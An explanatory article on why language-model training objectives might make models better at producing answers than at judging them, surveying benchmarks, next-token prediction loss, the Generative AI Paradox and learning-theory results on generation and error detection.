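# Why training objectives could make language models better at producing answers than at judging them

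## Producing answers, judging answers, and how language models are trained

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by picking one continuation after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. People also use these models to judge text, for example by grading exam answers, reviewing computer code or checking the work of other models. Researchers disagree about whether the training that makes a model good at writing answers also makes it good at judging them, and some suspect that it improves judging less than writing.

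### One problem, three tasks

Take a small arithmetic problem. Train tickets cost 18 dollars each, a group of seven gets 20 dollars off the total, and the question is what the group pays. Someone hands in this solution:

1. Seven tickets cost 7 × 18 = 116 dollars.
2. After the discount, 116 − 20 = 96 dollars remain.
3. The group pays 96 dollars.

The right answer is 106 dollars, because 7 × 18 is 126. A model can be given the question alone and asked to write a solution. It can also be given the question with the solution above and asked either whether that solution is right or which step goes wrong. *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (2024), a test of mathematical reasoning, has a separate prompt for each of these three tasks. Finding the wrong step requires a rule for the steps after a mistake, since the subtraction in step 2 is valid but starts from a wrong number. *ProcessBench*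 (Zheng et al., 2024) settles this by asking only for the earliest wrong step, or for a statement that every step is correct.

Writing the solution is generation, which means producing an answer, text or solution in response to a prompt. The other two tasks are evaluation, or judging, which covers deciding whether a given answer is correct or good, choosing among several answers, and answering questions about an answer.

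One model can score very differently on solving problems, judging solutions, and finding the first mistake in a wrong solution. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on all three tasks, using 100 solutions to mathematics problems. Half the solutions were wrong, and people had marked the first mistake in each of those. When a model judged a solution, it could see its own attempt at the same problem.

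| Model | Problems solved | Solutions judged correctly | First mistake placed within one sentence of the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 88% | 68% |
| Gemma3-27B | 67% | 86% | 39% |
| An unnamed state-of-the-art model | 93% | 91% | 82% |

The two weaker models look like much better judges than solvers, partly because random guessing would score 50% on the judging task and close to nothing on the solving task. Gemma nearly matches Qwen at solving and at right-or-wrong verdicts but finds the mistake far less often, so a good score on verdicts is weak evidence that a model can identify what is wrong with an answer. The verdicts also depend on the solution the judge is shown. When Han and colleagues supplied an incorrect one, judging accuracy fell to 60% for Qwen, 51% for Gemma and 81% for the strongest model.

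Models' abilities to solve and to judge differ more when problems have no solution. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models valid mechanics problems and others made impossible by changing one value or assumption. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of 30 impossible ones. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 19 valid problems but rejected only 7 impossible ones. Across all 14 models, those that solved more valid problems still generally rejected more impossible ones, and some of the newest models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, rejected all 30.

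Some failures in that experiment came from how the models reported their verdicts. Three recent models failed to reject a total of 12 impossible problems, but in 11 of those replies the model stated the flaw, answered a repaired version of the problem and still marked the original "solved". In a later run, Yang and Wang changed the labels from "solved" or "cannot solve" to "solved" or "flawed", and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 4.8's rejections rose from 9 to 30 out of 30, while the number of valid problems it solved fell from 24 to 19. A low judging score can therefore come from how the experimenter asks for the verdict.

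### Worse than what?

The claim that models judge answers worse than they produce them is different from the claim that models judge worse than people who produce equally well. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems and judges 80% of given solutions correctly, while people who also solve 60% judge 95% correctly. The second claim is then true and the first is false, at least if the percentages can be compared directly. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from its image experiments, in which models picked out the right picture more reliably than models drew it but still did worse at picking than people.

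Here, an evaluation deficit means that a model judges answers worse than one would expect from how well it produces them. That expectation must come from either people or the model's own production, and a claim of a deficit means little unless we know which. Researchers more often report the opposite pattern, called the generation–verification gap, in which a model checks answers more reliably than it produces them.

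Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also use the same name for a more specific measurement in *Mind the Gap*. They had each model write 128 answers to every question and rate its own answers, then kept those with good ratings. Their gap is the gain in accuracy from this filtering. It can be positive even when judging accuracy is below solving accuracy. For example, suppose a model gets 60 answers in 100 right and its verdicts are correct 55% of the time, on right and wrong answers alike. It keeps 33 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, so about 65% of the kept answers are correct. Filtering gains almost five points, although the verdicts are barely better than guessing. A positive gap of this kind shows only that a model's verdicts carry some information about its answers. Even so, the smallest models in the study gained nothing under nearly every way of asking for the verdict, although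 they could solve some of the problems.

Other researchers look at whether a model agrees with itself. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, started from a test that asks a model for an answer, then asks it whether that answer is correct, and counts a "yes" as consistent. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that even the strongest models sometimes give high probability to answers that they then reject. This inconsistency alone is weak evidence that models are worse at judging answers than at producing them, since a model that rejects its own wrong answer has judged well.

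Another problem with comparing the probability of writing an answer to the probability of approving it is that the first depends on how common the answer is as well as how correct it is. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of noble gases. A model asked to name one will write "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though it should accept both.

### Why many researchers expect judging to be easier

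The usual argument that checking is easier than solving is about search. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) says that a solver has to discover a sequence of deductive steps from the problem to the conclusion, while a checker only has to confirm that each step follows. Checking saves little work in the ticket problem, because catching the mistake more or less requires redoing the multiplication. Looking at the last digit won't help, since 116 and 126 both end in 6. Checking saves more work when there are more wrong turns a solver could take.

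Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that "the" generation–verification gap is really at least three different things.

A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition. "What is the capital of France?" requires the model to produce "Paris", while "Is Paris the capital of France?" requires only a yes or a no. Psychologists have long studied the same difference in human memory. The size of the measured gap depends on which wrong answers are proposed, since "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". It also depends on how often the proposed answers are correct. If nine in ten are correct, a model that always answers yes scores 90%, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score that such a fixed strategy would get.

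A computational gap is the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it. A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route takes one pass along it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly on every large network. Davidson and colleagues write that for many problems finding is provably harder than checking, which overstates what mathematicians have established. For problems like this one, whether finding is harder depends on whether P equals NP, which is still an open question.

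The third kind of gap is aesthetic. A reader can recognize great prose without being able to write it, and a model can rate a stronger model's text above its own without being able to write as well. This gap is the hardest to study because there are no correct answers to check against, and the training data that shaped a model's preferences is presumably too scattered to trace.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to score correct responses above incorrect ones by a fixed margin while its probability of writing a correct response grows by no more than a constant factor. A model can therefore get better at judging answers without getting much better at producing them. An evaluation deficit would require production to outpace judgment, which the theorem does not rule out.

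*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that judging is always easier than producing. Its argument concerns formal grammars, the rule systems behind programming languages. A program that generates strings from a grammar can choose which rules to apply, while a program that recognizes strings must handle whatever string it receives. The same seems to be true of solutions, since a writer can pick a familiar method but a judge has to follow the method the writer used, even if it is strange. Peyrichou adds that generation becomes at least as hard as recognition when it has to meet tight constraints, and a question with a single right answer is a tight constraint. So it is reasonable to expect judging to be easier in general, but that doesn't establish that it is easier in any particular case.

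### How developers train a current model

Most leading companies disclose little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI discloses nearly everything about its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of training stages that can serve as an example. Each stage adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers its behavior depends on, in many small steps. The stages differ in the text the model is given and in how the developers score the result.

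Next-token prediction comes first and takes most of the training time. Developers feed in passages from web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources, divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the actual text up to that point. Training scores the model on the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the passage, then adjusts the weights to make that token more likely in that context. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then 50 or 100 billion more to accustom it to long documents. For the larger version, these steps took about 47 of the 56 days of training. If a passage contained "7 × 18 = 116", training would make 116 more likely there, just as it would make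 126 more likely in a passage with the correct product. Because the score measures agreement with the text, the model practices finding mistakes only where the next tokens happen to point one out.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, turns a model that continues documents into one that responds to requests. The model trains on prompts, each paired with a response worth imitating. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this stage still uses next-token prediction. After this training, the model tends to respond to a question with a well-formed answer. Developers could also include prompts that present a flawed solution, paired with responses that identify the flaw, and the model would learn to produce criticism in the same way.

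Each example in preference training is a prompt with two responses, one of which people or another model preferred. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict such preferences. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Both methods depend on somebody's judgment. In the older method, the reward model learns to imitate that judgment, while the language model that people eventually use learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

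Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires problems whose answers a computer can check. The model receives only the problem and writes its own attempts, which a fixed rule scores, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one. In a common version, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, and training adjusts its weights to make attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the resources that went into Olmo 3, describes the work as two jobs, one producing attempts and the other updating the weights on them. The Olmo developers discarded problems that the model solved too often, because it had little left to learn from them.

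This last kind of scoring is coarse, as Han and colleagues point out, because it depends only on the final answer. The ticket solution that ends in 96 dollars gets no reward, even for its correct subtraction. An attempt that reached 106 through two mistakes that cancel out would get full reward. If an attempt includes a line that rechecks the multiplication, the reward for that line depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The checking program judges the attempt, and the model doesn't have to.

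Researchers interpret this training in three ways. Some argue that it gives models far more practice at producing text than at judging it, which leaves them worse at judging. Others argue that a model could not reliably produce good answers unless it already had the ability to tell them from bad ones, so any weakness in judging comes from how people elicit its judgments. Skeptics argue that models imitate the surface patterns of text both when answering and when judging, so neither a fluent answer nor a confident verdict is evidence that they understand what makes an answer correct.

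## The case that next-token prediction trains production and not judgment

The argument starts from the loss, the number that developers try to lower during pretraining, the stage of next-token prediction. It adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a lot if the model gave it a low probability. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper about reducing factual errors, calls next-token prediction the predominant objective for pretraining. The preceding text always comes from the training corpus, which researchers call teacher forcing.

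Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and treat each word as one token. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the loss works out like this:

| Next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| capital | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| of | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Australia | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Canberra | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| **Sum** | | **15.94** |

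Now suppose another page contains "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.25. The first five words add the same as before, the last adds 1.39, and the total is 16.63. The false sentence has the higher loss only because the model gave its last word a lower probability. If the two probabilities were swapped, the true sentence would have the higher loss.

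In both cases, training raises the score of the word that appears in the text by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. The value of 1 − p is 0.5 for "Canberra" and 0.75 for "Sydney", so training raises the false word's score more because the model expected it less.

The formula for next-token prediction loss has no term for whether a sentence is correct. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" appears four times in the corpus, followed by "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" once. The average loss on the last word is lowest, at 0.56, when the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 75% and "Sydney" 25%. A model that gave "Canberra" 99% and "Sydney" 1% would be closer to the truth, but its average loss would be 1.16.

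Next-token prediction trains a model to judge answers only where the training text contains judgments, such as the reply "That's wrong, it's Canberra". Even then, the model is trained to predict whatever the person wrote, whether or not the correction is right.

### Do errors get filtered out anyway?

Training might still favor correct text if correct text is easier to learn. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this on small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would give the correct solution 50% of the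 total.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% on the correct solution, while three smaller models put less than 50% on it. When the errors came from one false rule applied consistently, the figure was between 43.5% and 48.8% at all four sizes. It fell below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. In a separate experiment with a different false rule, the largest model slightly favored the correct solution, putting 55.6% on it. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference.

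A more common way of scoring makes the preference for truth look much larger. It compares the correct solution with only one particular wrong solution, and the 86-million-parameter model gives the correct one a higher probability 87% of the time. But if a model spreads the probability of an error over ten possible forms, the correct solution can be more probable than each of them even when the ten together are just as probable as the correct solution.

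So the claim that true and false text count equally in training holds up fairly well for consistent falsehoods, such as common misconceptions, and less well for random errors. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment measures which solution a model would write, not which one it would judge correct.

### The Generative AI Paradox

In 2023, West, Lu and colleagues turned the general argument into a hypothesis that people could test. *The Generative AI Paradox* proposes that generative models, "trained directly to reproduce expert-like outputs", acquire an ability to generate that does not depend on understanding those outputs and can exceed it. In people, it says, basic understanding almost always comes before expert-level production. For a task t, with g for performance at generating and u for performance at understanding, the formal statement is:

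g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Under the hypothesis, if a person produces as well as the model does, we should expect the person to understand better than the model by more than a reasonably large margin ε. Because the comparison is with people, a model could fit the hypothesis and still judge answers better than it produces them.

One language experiment tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization, common sense and inference from one sentence to another. Each model wrote its own responses, which crowd workers judged, and also picked the correct response from a set of candidates. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing responses but lost to them at choosing the correct one, and on 7 both models did.

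In this experiment, the human scores for production and for choosing come from different people. For production, West and colleagues asked workers to rate the datasets' reference answers, which people had written earlier. For choosing, they took the majority vote of three workers. The experiment therefore doesn't directly measure how well people who produce answers as well as GPT-4 can judge them. The majority vote probably also somewhat overstates how well a single person judges.

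On XSUM, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong options came from unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. People were consistently accurate on both kinds. To make the hard options, the researchers replaced up to two names or other details in the article with others from the same article, then had GPT-4 write a summary of the altered version.

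A score of 19% is worse than guessing among five options, so GPT-4 must have favored the wrong ones, which it had written itself. Crowd workers in the same study often preferred GPT-4's writing to the human reference answers because it was longer, more elegant and more informative. A bias toward its own style may therefore explain part of the drop in GPT-4's score. That would still be a failure of judgment, but a different one from being unable to tell whether a summary matches its article.

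The other language experiment tested models on their own texts. Given a summary, a model wrote a matching article, then had to choose the best summary of that article from several options. Given one line of dialogue, it wrote the conversation leading up to that line, then had to choose the line that best continued the conversation. The researchers used only texts that people had approved. Both models still often made mistakes, and people did better on the same questions about the models' texts. The researchers assumed but did not test that people would do at least as well on texts of their own.

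Some of the paper's examples are less convincing. In one, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends building a house. Two of them put up the framework, walls and roof, and the third "managed the plumbing and electrical fittings". When asked whether the plumbing came before or after the walls, GPT-4 answered that the story suggests it came after. The researchers counted this as an error because plumbing normally goes in before the walls, but the answer is a fair reading of the story.

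An appendix to the paper reports the opposite result. GPT-4 had to write text under strict constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as word 3, "beach" as word 7 and "math" as word 10. It was often better at judging whether its text met the constraint than at meeting it. The same pretraining produced both results, so the objective alone can't determine which ability is stronger.

### Four explanations that nobody had tested

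*The Generative AI Paradox* offers several possible causes. The main one is the training objective, which directly encourages a model to reconstruct its training text, and encourages understanding only where it helps the model do so. Human learning probably involves more than reproducing what one has seen.

Another argument is that a language model fits text by a great many authors rather than one individual. Its output may therefore have the right style and overall structure for a document of that kind but get wrong the details that a question would test.

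The amount of training text could matter too. An average person would need more than 32 years to read Wikipedia. A model that has seen so many existing solutions may be able to reuse one where a person would have to reason. The last proposed cause is economic pressure. People find generation harder and value it more, so developers may have chosen designs and training methods that favor it.

West and colleagues presented these as hypotheses for later work and tested none of them directly. A direct test would require training models that differ in only one respect, such as the objective or the amount of text, and comparing how well each model produces and judges answers.

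Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, came somewhat closer to testing the training objective. They had models write several answers to a question and then pick the best. A model with useful judgment should pick answers that score higher than ones drawn at random from the same set. In 54 of 56 comparisons across ordinary language models, the improvement over random was not statistically significant, and the models' picks often scored slightly worse.

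Jiang and colleagues then tried Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, whose pretraining largely involved filling in missing stretches of text. Picking gained an average of 5.0 points on trivia questions and 5.4 on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, but only 0.9 on arithmetic problems. This fits the idea that next-token prediction is part of the cause, but it is weak evidence because these models also differ from the earlier ones in their training data and in how much surrounding text they saw during training, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Both models still write their answers one token at a time, so the difference can't come simply from writing left to right.

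### Predicting well can require understanding

The first reply to this argument is that a model can't easily achieve a low loss without learning what the text is about. If a corpus contains homework marked by a teacher, for example, the model has to check the work to predict the marks well. Training can therefore produce understanding even though the loss isn't defined in terms of it.

Detecting falsehoods may help a model predict text even when the text doesn't say which claims are false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) observe that false statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, two events mentioned in the same article were both labeled certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more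 likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second better.

Ravfogel and colleagues built a small artificial world to measure the benefit. Each training text states one fact about each of two subjects. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of text it is reading can lower its loss on the second by

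H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

when the number of possible facts is very large. The gain is 1 bit if half the texts are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Simple models trained in this world first memorized the facts and later developed internal states that separated true statements from false ones, without ever receiving a label.

This counters the claim that next-token prediction gives a model no reason to track truth, but it doesn't show a full ability to judge. "True" in this world means the version that occurs most often for a subject, so a sufficiently popular misconception would count as true. The models also used the signal only to adjust their confidence in the next fact. This training never required them to turn it into an answer to "Is this correct?"

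*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a more abstract version of the reply. It shows that lowering the next-token loss can yield a model whose continuations of a passage no test of limited size can reliably distinguish from the original source's. Checking a sum is such a test. If nearly all the sums in the corpus are right, a model that often gets them wrong will fail it. This is a good argument that next-token prediction can teach a model to produce correct answers. For judgment, the result implies only that the model's verdicts will be like the ones in the corpus, including their mistakes.

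Davidson and colleagues tested more directly whether plain statements can teach a model to judge. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each, with no questions or verdicts. The models still learned to recognize the correct answer before they could reliably produce it. This is evidence against any version of the argument in which training on statements improves only production. But the models could already answer yes-or-no questions before the experiment, so the results don't show where that ability came from.

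Davidson and colleagues then replaced the answer to each fact with a new one and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new text didn't label the old answer as false. We would expect this kind of failure when that label is missing, and it could matter in practice because news of a change often leaves out what was replaced.

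### What newer models show

The closest recent counterpart to the 2023 experiments is *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), which uses solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems and shuffled the steps, removed an essential one, or replaced the argument with a circular one. In other cases they deleted necessary information from the question. They asked nine reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, to solve the original problems and grade the flawed solutions. They gave similar tasks to 195 people, each of whom both solved and graded.

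| | Problems solved | Flawed solutions with right answers graded as flawed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 74.5% |
| GPT o1 | at least 94.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT 5 | at least 94.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | 83.4% |

In this comparison the same people did both tasks, which fixes one weakness of the 2023 work. All nine models solved more problems than people did, and most graded less accurately. But the best of them graded more accurately, so models no longer always grade worse than people, even on a test built to expose that weakness. The people also worked only with grade-school problems, while the models' set included harder ones, which the models graded less accurately.

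The models' mistakes seem to come largely from checking the final answer instead of the argument. When the answer was also wrong, each of the nine models caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions. Sun and colleagues also took flawed solutions that four smaller open models had accepted and added one to the final answer without changing the reasoning. The models then rejected between 50% and 87% of them. A grader following the steps would have rejected both versions. The test's strictness may explain some of the gap, since people were also close to chance at noticing a missing step, and real graders often forgive one.

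Results from other recent experiments are more mixed. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered its own question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. These results resemble the 2023 finding that models have trouble answering questions about their own texts, but here the models may have failed at the rewriting rather than the judging, since nobody checked whether each new question was sound.

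*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) shows that strong models trained to predict text can still judge answers better than they produce them. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging whether individual answers were acceptable. On one type of problem, they scored 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively, when they had to list all the acceptable answers. This gap is not very surprising, because a complete list is hard to produce.

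None of these newer experiments varied the training objective. Sun and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct final answers, which comes after next-token prediction, but they say they did not test this. They also tried process reward models, which developers train to judge the individual steps of a solution, and these made similar mistakes on the flawed solutions. If a lack of training in judgment were the whole explanation, those models should have done much better.

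## What can be learned from correct examples alone

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can work out from a given kind of data, gives some support to the idea that training on text teaches models to produce answers but not to judge them. Several theorems show that, in many cases, a learner that sees only correct examples can eventually produce new examples that are always correct, but can't work out whether another producer ever makes a mistake.

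The framework goes back to E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 wanted to describe how children learn a grammar from the sentences they hear. He assumed that children hear many valid sentences and almost no labeled mistakes. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls this assumption contentious now, since some researchers argue that parents do signal errors. The assumption fits pretraining fairly well, because most text in a corpus isn't labeled as right or wrong.

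### The game

A learner plays against an adversary. Both know a countable list of candidate sets, meaning that the list can be infinite but its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary secretly picks one set as the target and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every member. The learner gives an answer after each example. It never sees a labeled non-member and is never told whether its answers are right.

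In identification, the learner has to name the target, while in generation it only has to output a member of the target that the adversary hasn't shown yet. The learner succeeds "in the limit" if all its answers are correct after some finite number of steps, and it doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer s, the set of all integers from −s upward. For example, s = 3 gives −3, −2, −1, 0 and so on.

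Generation is easy here. If the adversary shows 5, then every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6, 7 and 8. The learner can output one more than the largest number shown so far and will be right from the first step, without knowing which set is the target.

Identification is impossible. A learner could guess that the target starts at the lowest number shown so far. That works for every target with a lowest member, but if the target is all integers then the guess is wrong every time. Always guessing "all integers" fails for every other target. No cleverer strategy helps, by an argument that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give for a similar list:

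1. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". The learner has to guess this at some point. Otherwise the adversary just keeps counting, and "from 0 upward" is a target that the learner never names.
2. The adversary shows −1, then continues upward from where it stopped, until the learner guesses "from −1 upward".
3. The adversary shows −2, and so on forever.

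Every integer eventually appears, so the target is all integers, but the learner has named a wrong set infinitely many times.

Gold proved that identification fails even for simple families such as the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success. Every candidate needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer n, the set "from n upward". The number −3 alone is a tell-tale for "from −3 upward", since every smaller candidate starts above it. But the set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of integers has a lowest number, and the candidate that starts there contains the whole collection.

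*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) studies a learner that can make several guesses at once and needs only one to be right. It shows that k guesses are enough exactly when the list of candidate languages can be split into k shorter lists, within each of which a learner can identify the right language with one guess. Two guesses are therefore enough for the integers: "all integers" and "from the lowest number shown upward". But the learner still can't tell which guess is right, so it can't judge whether −1,000 belongs.

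### Producing new members is always possible

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of infinite sets. The integer example is an easy case because the learner can always find a number that belongs to every remaining candidate. In other cases, no such number exists. Suppose each candidate is an endless upward sequence with equal steps, such as 4, 7, 10, 13, plus any finite collection of stray integers. All the numbers seen so far could be strays, so the learner can't be certain of any new number. It can still succeed by adding the difference between the two largest numbers shown to the larger one. Once all the strays have appeared, the two largest numbers will eventually both belong to the sequence, and every output from then on will be valid.

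At step t of the general method, the learner looks at the first t candidates on the list and crosses out any that don't contain all the examples shown so far. It keeps a remaining candidate only if that candidate lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. It then outputs a new member of the last candidate it kept.

This works because if a candidate before the target on the list lacks some member of the target, the learner crosses out that candidate when the missing member appears. After finitely many steps, every remaining candidate before the target contains the whole target, so the learner keeps the target too. The last candidate it keeps is then either the target or a subset of it, so its output is valid either way. The learner never identifies which of the kept candidates is the target, and its outputs may come from only a narrow part of the target.

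A simple learner that keeps the first candidate set consistent with its examples can get stuck on one that is too large, because no valid example will ever contradict it. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues that a code model doesn't need to recover the complete grammar of Python, only to keep producing valid programs.

### Detecting errors is as hard as naming the target

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, added a judge to this game. They treat each candidate set as a possible world and its members as the statements true in it. The judge, called a detector, receives true statements one at a time and can check whether a given model can produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model can produce anything false, or "hallucinate".

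A detector provably exists for a countable list exactly when a learner can identify the target from that list. One direction is straightforward. If a learner can identify the target, the detector takes the learner's current guess and checks more and more statements for one that the model can produce but the guess excludes.

Conversely, we can use a working detector to identify the target. We run the detector on each candidate as though it were a model's output, then choose the earliest candidate that passes and contains all the examples so far. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks part of the target, and the detector eventually rules out those that are too large, which the examples alone could never rule out.

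In the integer example, suppose a model can produce every integer. If the target is all integers, the model never errs. If the target is "from −3 upward", it errs whenever it produces −4 or anything lower. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector flags the model as wrong, which it must eventually do because the target might be "from 0 upward". The adversary then shows −1 and continues upward until the detector flags the model again. If this repeats forever with −2, −3 and so on, the target is all integers and the model was never wrong, but the detector has flagged it infinitely many times.

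One labeled non-member is enough to show that the model makes errors. If −8 is labeled as outside the target, for example, the target can't be all integers. If the target is all integers, the detector never receives such a label, so a detector that answers "no errors" until it receives one is correct from the start.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that the same rule works for every countable list, provided that the detector eventually sees every possible statement, correctly labeled true or false. Under this rule, the detector reports that the model errs as soon as it finds a statement labeled false that the model can produce. With correct labels, that result is final, but a result of "no errors" is always provisional because the next label could overturn it.

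### What the theorems leave out

These results compare an easy kind of production with a very demanding kind of judgment. The generator can choose any new valid statement, while the detector has to be right about everything a model could ever produce. The impossibility disappears for single statements. A judge that accepts a statement only after seeing it among the examples will eventually be right about each statement, because every true one appears at some point and no false one does. This judge is useless for statements it hasn't seen yet, but it meets the same "in the limit" standard. So the theorem doesn't imply that a model trained only on correct arithmetic would fail to notice that 7 × 18 isn't 116.

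Production isn't always the easier task either. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) compares generation with prediction, where a learner uses labeled examples to classify new ones. It finds that some families of sets allow generation but not prediction, and others the reverse. Suppose the target is all the positive whole numbers except one. A judge that accepts every number is wrong about only one. But no number of examples fixed in advance guarantees that a generator's next output will be valid, because that output might be the missing number.

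The theorems also ignore computing time, which can reverse the asymmetry. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) requires the learner to work from a limited number of random valid examples in a limited time, and to produce new ones with roughly equal probability. Its construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the owner of the key can make. Assuming that a certain kind of secure signature exists, there is a family of sets for which a learner can quickly find a rule that fits any labeled examples, but no fast method can learn to produce new members as required.

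The impossibility results still matter even though nobody chooses a training corpus to confuse a model. Charikar and colleagues also studied examples drawn at random, and found that if a learner can't identify the target in the limit, it can't guarantee that its probability of error shrinks to zero at any rate. Karbasi and colleagues say that their results also carry over to random examples. A stronger objection to applying these results is that no finite corpus reaches the limit, and the theorems put no bound on how many examples a learner needs before its answers become reliable.

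A learner can succeed in the limit without ever knowing that it has succeeded. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) call generation "certifiable" if the learner can eventually be sure that its outputs are valid. In the integer example, it can be sure after one number. When the target is all the positive whole numbers except one, a learner can eventually produce only valid numbers by avoiding the lowest one it hasn't seen, but it can never be certain, because that number may be valid and not have appeared yet. Mansouri and colleagues show that for some lists, a learner can succeed but never be certain even if it may ask whether particular items are valid.

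Never erring again is a stricter standard than we ask of any real model. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows a generator to keep making mistakes as long as their share of its outputs stays below a limit. Even when that share must fall to zero, generation becomes possible for some uncountable collections where it otherwise isn't. Karbasi and colleagues leave open the matching problem for judges, detecting whether a model's errors exceed some threshold. Solving it would be more useful in practice than detecting whether a model errs at all, since we already know that current models sometimes do.

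The detection theorem does not involve prompts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their generation theorem to prompts, but only to those that have a valid completion. People also ask models questions that have no right answer, like the impossible mechanics problems that Yang and Wang used. To respond well to those questions, a model has to judge the question before it produces anything.

### Labeled errors and contrasting pairs

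Real corpora contain unmarked falsehoods as well as corrections and other labeled errors. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to a model trained on such a corpus, and neither does the positive theorem, which requires a label for every false statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some are wrong. One label is enough in the integer example, but that is weak evidence about other lists.

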